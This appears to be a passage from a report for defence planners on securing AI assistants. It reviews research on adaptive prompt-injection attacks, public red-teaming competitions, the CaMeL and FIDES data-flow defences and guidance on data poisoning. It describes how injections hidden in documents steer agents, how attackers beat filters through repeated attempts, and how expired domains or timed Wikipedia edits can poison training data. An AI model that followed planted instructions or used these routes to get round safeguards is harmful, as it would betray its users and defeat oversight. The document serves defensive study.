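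The guarantee weakens quickly when the same secret is in several records. With five copies, the exponent becomes 10 and the factor about 22,000, so the probability of the one-in-a-million answer could rise to 2.2%, before counting *δ*. An agency would therefore have to treat all reports about one informant as a single record, which requires knowing which reports those are.

Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping how much each training example can change the weights, then adding random noise to the combined change. The model still learns patterns that occur in thousands of examples, but facts found in only a few are mostly lost in the noise.

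Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, shows how much capability a model can lose when trained with differential privacy. Google trained it from scratch with *ε* of at most 2, treating each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. Google's researchers gave it 50-token openings from its training data and detected no memorised continuations, but they judged it about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. It answered about 11% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of the same size. On yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, VaultGemma scored about 62% and Gemma 3 about 63%.

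Differential privacy mainly makes a model worse at learning rare facts, which are what an intelligence agency would hope it learns from secret reports. The method is better suited to teaching a model military vocabulary, abbreviations and report formats, which recur across thousands of documents. The department could keep names and locations out of the training data and leave them in a library where software checks each reader's access.

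## Defences under adaptive attack: the twelve-defence study

Microsoft's classifier, which the EchoLeak email got past, is one of many defences meant to stop hostile text from taking control of a model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such defences and found attack success rates above 90% for most, although developers had originally reported rates near zero for the majority. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

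The gap exists mainly because most earlier tests reused known attacks, whereas this team used adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker designs an attack with knowledge of the defence and adjusts it after each failure.

### Four kinds of defence

Prompting defences change the wording around the outside text. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model distinguish the user's words from outside text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. RPO adds automatically optimised wording to prevent jailbreaks.

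Training defences fine-tune a model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist new ones. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this for prompt injections, and Circuit Breakers for jailbreaks.

Filters work like Microsoft's classifier. The team tested Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

Secret-keeping defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a checking model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document being checked. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the document instead. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction to make that call probably came from the document.

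The researchers attacked these defences with programs that proposed attacks, scored the results and improved on the best attempts. More than 500 people also attacked the defences, competing for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows how seven of the defences performed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The attack success rate is the share of 80 scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded. The fixed attack is a standard template, while the adaptive program had up to 800 attempts per scenario. The fourth column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding scenarios where the program never succeeded.

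| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

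The two prompting defences gave almost no protection against the adaptive program. PIGuard did best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence, and few offices would accept that.

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the adaptive program reached 96%. Attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the team evaded it in every case.

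The human participants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, at least one person succeeded each time, and the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the program had a single run. The program's rate was not far below the 75% achieved by the best individual who attempted all 29.

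Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. They did not limit computing power to what an ordinary criminal could afford, and they gave the program each filter's confidence score for detecting an attack. A foreign intelligence service could afford the computing, but it would rarely have access to a military filter's confidence scores. Keeping the defence secret also helped a little. Against MELON on an open model from Meta, the program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked and in 95% with it.

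The researchers left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack could not succeed against such designs in most of the scenarios.

### What a fixed test measures

A fixed test set is a list of attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers can train a model on those attacks or similar ones, and it will then pass by recognising their wording. The score measures resistance to these known attacks, but a real attacker who fails with one of them will write another.

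With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but the adaptive program succeeded in 75% of them. A worthless filter added to this model could therefore have received a perfect score if it was tested only against the fixed attack.

Other researchers have found the same pattern, though the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat all eight injection defences tested, each more than half the time. The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which covers several of Nasr's twelve defences. On one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap probably depends on how much effort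 goes into the attack, so a low success rate for adaptive attacks is convincing only if the testers tried hard to break the defence.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups, in which the attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That result doesn't extend to paraphrased secrets, which output filters tend to miss.

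Automated scoring can also mislead testers. In Nasr's study, an attacking program learned to score highly against StruQ by repeating a string many times, without defeating the defence. The researchers therefore checked every reported success by hand. A military programme that tests thousands of prompts automatically would need to check at least a sample of the reported successes by hand.

A fixed test is still worth running after every update because it takes little effort and a failure is a clear warning, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the defence works.

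### Public competitions against agents

Public competitions are harder to prepare for because participants keep inventing attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times (about 3.4%). Attacks succeeded against every model for every type of forbidden behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

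A second competition, in late 2025, focused on indirect injections and required the attacker to hide the result from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes by 464 participants in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 tasks.

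Resistance to attack depended more on who had made a model than on how capable it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science exam, but attacks succeeded on Gemini nearly twice as often. A defence ministry therefore can't assume that the most capable model is also the most secure.

The researchers reran some of the successful attacks on other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. A fixed test set built from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look invulnerable.

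Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. That is reasonable for an average attacker, but a professional team with the same information could do better, since the rates include attempts by beginners and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes.

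Gray Swan ran five more rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Repeated rounds suit the problem better than a single large test because both the models and the attacks change every few months.

### Results for the latest models

Developers have greatly improved their models' resistance to known injections. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results on a Gray Swan test from July 2026. Attackers beat Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases at the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they beat Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. In a separate test of agents that operate a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios,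 according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The Gray Swan test is good, but its attacks are fixed. TechFeed describes it as 1,130 stored attacks in 28 scenarios, developed with the British and American government institutes that test AI. Anthropic adopted it because its models had nearly reached the top score on an older set, and they will presumably do the same on this one.

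Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than the other models evaluated. A model can thus become more resistant to injected instructions without getting better at refusing a disloyal user's requests.

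OpenAI's newest detailed figures come from an August update on GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The attacker was another OpenAI model, GPT-Red, which the company also uses to make its models more robust (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The low rates may therefore partly reflect Sol's adaptation to GPT-Red's methods, and an attacker using different methods could do better.

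Jailbreak resistance can fall from one model version to the next. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz records in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company reported regressions in jailbreak resistance for GPT-6.2 and then adjusted the models' refusals. A customer who had tested the September model and then accepted the update would have been relying on an outdated result.

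Google's Gemini 4 Argon now has the best published score on Gray Swan's public tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that attackers beat it in 2.3% of cases across 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions. It is not entirely independent, because it also develops tests with Nvidia and runs competitions that AI companies sponsor, but Nvidia's last place does not suggest favouritism.

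In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Google's own researchers (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) had 16 cooperating agents attack each model in 100 scenarios. The attackers succeeded more often when a stronger model powered them. When Argon itself powered them, they beat Argon in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash powered them, they beat Argon in none or almost none within 150 attempts. A model's resistance can therefore fall without any change to the model, because attackers have acquired a better one.

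The attackers' goals in that study were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. This makes the test stricter than Gray Swan's, since a model might follow a harmless instruction and still refuse a damaging one. The researchers also switched off Google's external safety filters. The product as sold would probably do better, but it is hard to say by how much.

Attacks succeeded in 99 of the 100 scenarios against the study's three open-weight models and against Google's older Gemini 3.6 Flash. This is awkward for armed forces, because the models they can inspect most thoroughly for backdoors seem to be among the easiest to control through a document. The version of a vendor's model also matters. Within 150 attempts, attacks succeeded against the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66 scenarios, about five times as many as against Argon.

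### The arithmetic of persistence

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 200, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 139 attempts and 95% after 598.

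Real attempts are not independent. Some tasks and models are much harder to attack than others, so a long run of failures suggests that the attacker has picked a hard target and will probably keep failing. The formula therefore overstates the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and over 99% within 100.

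Dziemian's competition shows the same effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and beat 13 of the 37 tasks. If they had spread the attempts evenly over the tasks, and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have beaten about 30.

The formula underestimates an attacker's success when the attacker learns from failure. In Kurakin's study, the attacking agents beat Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. At a constant success rate per attempt, they would have reached about 26% by 320 attempts, but they reached 34%. A hundred scenarios are too few to measure the difference precisely, but it fits what Nasr and colleagues saw when a program attacked Data Sentinel. The program failed at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into a working attack.

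The 63% is therefore probably too high for a fixed list of attacks, but it may be too low for a capable attacker who sees the results and adjusts, and armed forces have to plan for that attacker. Such an attacker can also send a working injection to many other users, which the formula does not account for.

### What imperfect defences are worth

Developers do not claim that low attack success rates solve the problem. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic has called even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker a meaningful risk. The large vendors combine several defences and argue that an imperfect defence still stops careless attackers, slows careful ones and triggers alarms.

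Some evidence supports this. PIGuard raised the typical number of attempts needed against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, even in the scenarios where it eventually failed. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, extra safeguards cut the attack success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to Anthropic figures quoted by the blog SuperAlign.

The number of attempts an attack needs matters most when each attempt carries a risk for the attacker. Suppose each attempt on a military network has a 5% chance of starting an investigation. An attacker who needs 13 attempts would escape notice about half the time (0.95^13), but one who needs 46 would do so only about 9% of the time (0.95^46). Failed attempts in a public competition carry no penalty, whereas a secret network would log an insider's attempts under that person's name, and the penalty could be prison.

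This argument is weaker for outsiders. A foreign agency that emails a hostile document to a headquarters risks little if a filter catches it. The agency can also practise on the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, where the Pentagon would see none of the failures, and send only the attack that worked best. The high transfer rates in Dziemian's study suggest that practice on one strong model is useful against others. The agency would still have to guess at the military system's filters and instructions, and would often not learn whether the email had worked. These are good reasons to keep the details of a military defence secret, as long as its testers know them.

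Someone also has to investigate the alarms. If each of GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users had one document checked per day, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000 would raise 500 false alarms a day. Overworked analysts would soon begin to dismiss alarms.

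## Controlling data flow instead of detecting attacks: the CaMeL design

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses ordinary software to control what each model receives and what its output can affect, because a model may follow any instruction in its input. Most of the defences in the twelve-defence study instead try to recognise hostile text or get the model to ignore it.

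### One request, step by step

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees the contents of emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads those contents but has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this split in 2023, and his article *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains what CaMeL adds to it. The planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. The software that runs this program, called an interpreter, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

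Suppose an officer asks the assistant to send the readiness report to Major Hale, whose address is in the exercise notes. A contractor who can edit the notes has added a sentence telling any AI system to use a different address. The planning model writes a program with four steps:

1. Fetch the exercise notes.
2. Have the quarantined model find Major Hale's address in them, and accept only an answer in the form of an email address.
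3. Fetch the readiness report.
4. Email the report to the address from step 2.

In step 2, the quarantined model follows the planted sentence and returns the contractor's address. The answer has the right form, so the program continues. But the interpreter has tagged the address as derived from the notes, an untrusted source. Before step 4, it applies the email policy, which requires a recipient the department already trusts. The contractor's address fails this check, so the interpreter blocks the message or holds it for the officer's approval.

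Separating the two models would not have stopped this attack, because the plan called for an email to whatever address step 2 produced. Debenedetti's team identified this gap in Willison's original proposal, and the check on the recipient closes it. If the officer had typed the address into the request, the planted sentence could not have changed the recipient.

The separation does stop attacks that need an extra action, such as forwarding a personnel list, because no line of the program performs that action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorted the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks in the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark by whether the plan contained a step the attacker could use. In 97 pairs it contained none. In the other 47, as with Major Hale's address, the plan could serve the attacker's purpose, so only a check on the data could stop the attack.

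The split also offers some privacy. The planning model has to be capable, but a smaller model on the department's own computers could read the documents. The planning model's vendor would then see the officer's request but not the documents.

### What CaMeL does and does not guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity: the agent can only follow a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's branches runs, but cannot add one. The second is that the policy applies to every tool call.

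Neither part ensures that the content of an answer is true. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule. Similarly, Major Hale could receive a summary that understates the fuel shortage.

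How well the second part works depends on how good the policy is. If the list of trusted addresses still includes a contractor who left last year, the interpreter will send him the report. An attacker could also substitute another officer on the list, unless the policy checks who may read the report. Someone has to write and update such rules for every tool. The department's classification labels also contain frequent errors, which would carry over into any rule that relies on them.

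A deceived user can also defeat the design. Willison worries that people who are constantly asked for approval will start accepting every request, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. A user may also paste hostile text into their own prompt, which the planning model treats as trusted.

CaMeL also assumes that the planning model has not been poisoned. If a document contains the trigger for a backdoor, only the quarantined model will read it, and that model cannot call tools. This is an improvement over an ordinary agent. But a trigger such as a unit designation could easily appear in the officer's request, and then only the policy could stop a poisoned planning model from misusing the tools.

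The interpreter can also have flaws. Garby and colleagues found that untrusted text could count as trusted once it was inserted into a longer text. They also found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it, but not when the condition causes the program to leave it unchanged, so the unchanged value can reveal the secret. Programmers can repair these errors, but Debenedetti's team has no mathematical proof that the tracking is complete and describes work on one as a crucial next step.

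### Tasks completed and extra cost

Published task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites the original evaluation, in which CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). That paper promotes a rival design, and its test connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, so the 30% may be unfairly low.

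Garby and colleagues' tests suggest another reason for the spread. With policy checks switched off, CaMeL completed 67% of the banking tasks using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 71% using Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, for example by paying a bill, and the checks block payment of genuine bills as well as forged ones. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in completed tasks from designs of this kind at up to 30% compared with unprotected agents.

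CaMeL also uses more computing than an unprotected agent. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents another competing design, measured 6.09 million tokens for CaMeL on AgentDojo, more than seven times the 0.82 million for an unprotected agent. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model that probably often failed to write correct programs, so a stronger model might need fewer attempts.

### Secrecy rules and integrity rules

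Armed forces have had formal rules about information flow since the 1970s, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, devised a model to protect classified files. Under this model, a program may not read data above its own security level or write data to a lower one. The second rule prevents a program that handles secrets from copying them into an unclassified file.

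Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed these rules a few years later to protect trustworthy data from corruption. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself.

An assistant on a secret network might read an unclassified news report that contains a planted instruction. Bell and LaPadula's rules allow this, since a program at the secret level may read anything below it. If the assistant follows the instruction and cancels a fuel delivery, every secrecy check passes because no secret has moved to a lower level. Biba's strict policy would have stopped the assistant from reading the report.

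Prompt injection is therefore mainly an integrity failure, in which someone without authority influences an action. A network built around secrecy, such as SIPR, controls who may read a document, but a classification marking doesn't show who wrote the document or who could have altered it. Secrecy rules still help after an injection succeeds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that they limit where the injection can send data, although they don't prevent the injection itself.

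Strict use of Biba's rules would make most assistants useless, because they could not read any outside data. Biba also described a softer policy, under which a program may read untrustworthy data but then drops to that data's trust level. The rule David C passed on, about lowering a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, is essentially the same. CaMeL avoids the drop by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model.

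### Microsoft's FIDES

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES that gives every piece of data both a secrecy label and an integrity label. The secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one report, and B, C and D may read another, then only people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

FIDES can send the summary only to B and C. This rule would keep the truck forecast from anyone not entitled to all three underlying records, but it would not restrict the forecast further, even though the forecast is more sensitive than any of them. For integrity, the list of possible authors grows instead of shrinking, because anyone who could have written either report could have influenced the summary.

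CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads any data, whereas FIDES chooses one action at a time. FIDES hides untrusted results from its planning model. The planner can view a result on request, but it then loses permission for actions that require trusted data. It can also send a yes-or-no question to a quarantined model, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. Hostile text can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

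The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed. The checks are the label-based policies, and the third column shows results for an otherwise ordinary agent with these checks added.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
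| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, no attack succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. FIDES with checks completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four task types, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Part of that gap arose because GPT-4o had difficulty working with hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

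### Simpler patterns and the Rule of Two

An organisation can apply the same principle without building an interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that achieve this to different degrees.

The most restrictive pattern is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never receives the results. This would suit a help desk that directs staff to the right form. A plan-then-execute agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and returns only a simple answer, such as whether the file is an invoice, so a hostile file can corrupt only the answer about itself. Context minimisation removes the user's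 wording before the model writes its answer, which helps against a malicious user. The remaining two patterns are Willison's pair of models and the program-writing version that CaMeL uses.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
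- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, such as human approval of its actions. The rule extends Willison's three conditions for theft by counting any change the agent makes as well as any message it sends, so it also covers sabotage, such as a cancelled delivery.

A procurement officer could apply the Rule of Two without understanding how a model works, which is a considerable advantage. However, an assistant that reads outside reports and secret files but only writes summaries satisfies the rule, and it could still describe a mined road as clear. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address misinformation in answers or users who approve actions without checking them.

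### Successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several CaMeL agents working together can be unsafe even when each is protected. They asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The first two agents handled this text as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which took the whole message as its user's request and emailed the records to the outside address.

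Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers had switched off policies on individual actions, and one such policy, a list of approved recipients, might have stopped the email. The risk still matters to a department whose staff build thousands of agents, because some of those agents will probably start passing work to one another.

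Garby and colleagues built an agent, RANDORI, to complete tasks that strict checks would otherwise block. It tests its program on an artificial copy of the environment before running it on real data. The program can also declare in advance that it will accept a specific piece of outside data for a sensitive action. Using GPT-5.2 with RANDORI's checks enabled, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share. Machine-checked proofs cover the interpreter's data tracking.

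Attacks on RANDORI succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the agent followed the user's instruction to pay whatever a file specified, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planning model has to prepare for everything the screen might show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The agent's plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo, and it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer it along a branch already in the plan, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicks it. Policies help little here, because a click has no fixed meaning that software can check.

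All these results come from simulated tasks. Some products already use a cruder control. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot Chat can read files on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

### Does safety remove the point of an agent?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks, which is a drawback for people who buy agents because they don't want to define every step in advance. But they argue that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable safety in any form.

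How much flexibility is lost depends on the work. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the planner must see untrusted content before choosing its next action. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks required this, but about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks did. Much military office work, such as collecting reports, summarising them and sending them to a known recipient, probably resembles the office and travel tasks.

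Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair to restricted designs. The unprotected agent's score assumes that it may do anything without asking, but a careful organisation would require a person to approve its consequential actions. They therefore count how many approvals each design needs. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and can ask the user to vouch for a document once instead of approving each resulting action. If a user emails it a list of ten tasks, for example, one decision can replace ten. Across AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. Fewer requests should also make people less likely to approve them without reading, but the researchers assumed that users would approve and did not test this.

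A buyer could choose a looser design, such as the system in *SecureClaw*, which lets the agent react to what it reads. That system completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and only four of the 629 attacks succeeded. However, those were the benchmark's standard attacks, and adaptive ones would probably succeed more often. CaMeL's guarantee about the plan, by contrast, does not depend on how an attacker words the injection.

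For armed forces, the objection applies most strongly to research. An intelligence analyst's agent has to follow leads nobody foresaw, so it should be free to read widely but unable to send messages or change records. An agent that orders spare parts does more predictable work and can follow a fixed plan.

The hardest case is an agent told to read an order and carry it out, because armed forces rely on written orders and a forged one looks much like a real one. Blocking all such tasks would be safe but impractical, and asking an officer to vouch for each document would be slow. A digital signature could be a sound basis for labeling an order as trusted, as long as the department controls who can sign.

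## Data-governance baselines: the 2025 joint guidance and the Pentagon's tailoring guide

A signed order can be trusted only if there are sound rules about who may sign it, and the other data in the pipeline needs similar rules. A data-governance baseline is the minimum set of controls that every system must meet for the origin, integrity, labelling, access and retention of its data. The joint guidance and the Pentagon's tailoring guide, both from 2025, come close to providing one for US military AI. An inspector could verify many of their controls, but those controls mostly protect data the military already holds, not the data that vendors used to train its models.

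### What an inspector could check

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published the broader document, *AI Data Security* (2025), in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sets out ten "recommended practical steps" for protecting the data used to build and run AI systems. The steps have no legal force, though other rules already require some of them, such as encryption. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, owners of national security systems and others to review the steps.

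Several steps rely on cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A digital signature also ties the file to whoever holds a secret key. The agencies want a signature on the original dataset and another from each person who later changes it. They want a provenance record too, which is a signed log of where the data came from and what happened to it. People can add entries to this log but can't alter old ones unnoticed.

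The table shows what an inspector could and could not establish about the main controls.

| Control | What an inspector could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | Whether each dataset has a named, approved source | Whether the source's content is true |
| Hashes | Whether a file still matches its recorded hash | Whether the file was clean at the time of recording |
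| Signatures | Whose key signed each version | Whether that person had read the data, or had lost the key |
| Provenance records | Whether anyone has altered the log | Whether someone left out a step |
| Classification | Whether every file has a label that the software enforces | Whether the label is right |
| Encryption | Which algorithm and certified equipment the system uses | What authorised users do with the decrypted data |
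| Deletion | Whether the operator wiped the drive or destroyed its encryption key | Whether copies survive elsewhere |
| Monitoring for drift | Whether the checks ran and who dealt with the alerts | Whether a poisoned model passed them |

Wiping the original files does not remove any text that a model has memorised from them.

The agencies advise that a system's output should generally be classified at the same level as its input. An inspector could easily check this rule, but it would set the level too low for answers that combine information, such as the truck forecast.

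Data drift is a change over time in the data a working system receives, such as the arrival of new equipment in supply reports, that makes the model less accurate. The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest tampering. This should catch a crude attack but not a dormant backdoor, and an insider who adds two or three false reports a month would produce a slow change that looks like drift.

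Later research has also weakened the case for some of the advice on poisoning. The agencies suggest adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are only a few of them. But a larger clean corpus gave little protection against the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

### A hash on a web dataset

Suppose a research group publishes a list of web pages in January for others to use as training data, with the address and a hash of each page. In March one of the domains expires. An attacker buys it and replaces the page with text designed to plant a backdoor. When a developer downloads the page in June, its hash no longer matches the one on the list, so the developer discards the page.

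The joint guidance calls this attack split-view poisoning because the curator and the developer see different versions of the same page. The NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset's expired domains to poison it for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a collection of captioned images. Hashing is an effective defence that takes little computation, and an inspector could confirm its use by recomputing a sample of the hashes.

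If the attacker had instead planted the same text in December, the research group would have computed its hash from the poisoned page. In June the hash would match and the developer would keep the page, because a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. An inspector would find that everyone had followed the procedure correctly.

Wikipedia is similarly vulnerable because it publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make a false edit shortly before a snapshot. Volunteers may correct the live page within the hour, but the error remains in the snapshot, and checking the snapshot's hash only confirms that the copy is unaltered. The agencies recommend taking pages in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them, but acknowledge that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

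Hash checks also reject pages with harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling or a new date, so a developer who applies the rule strictly will lose a lot of good text from sites that update often.

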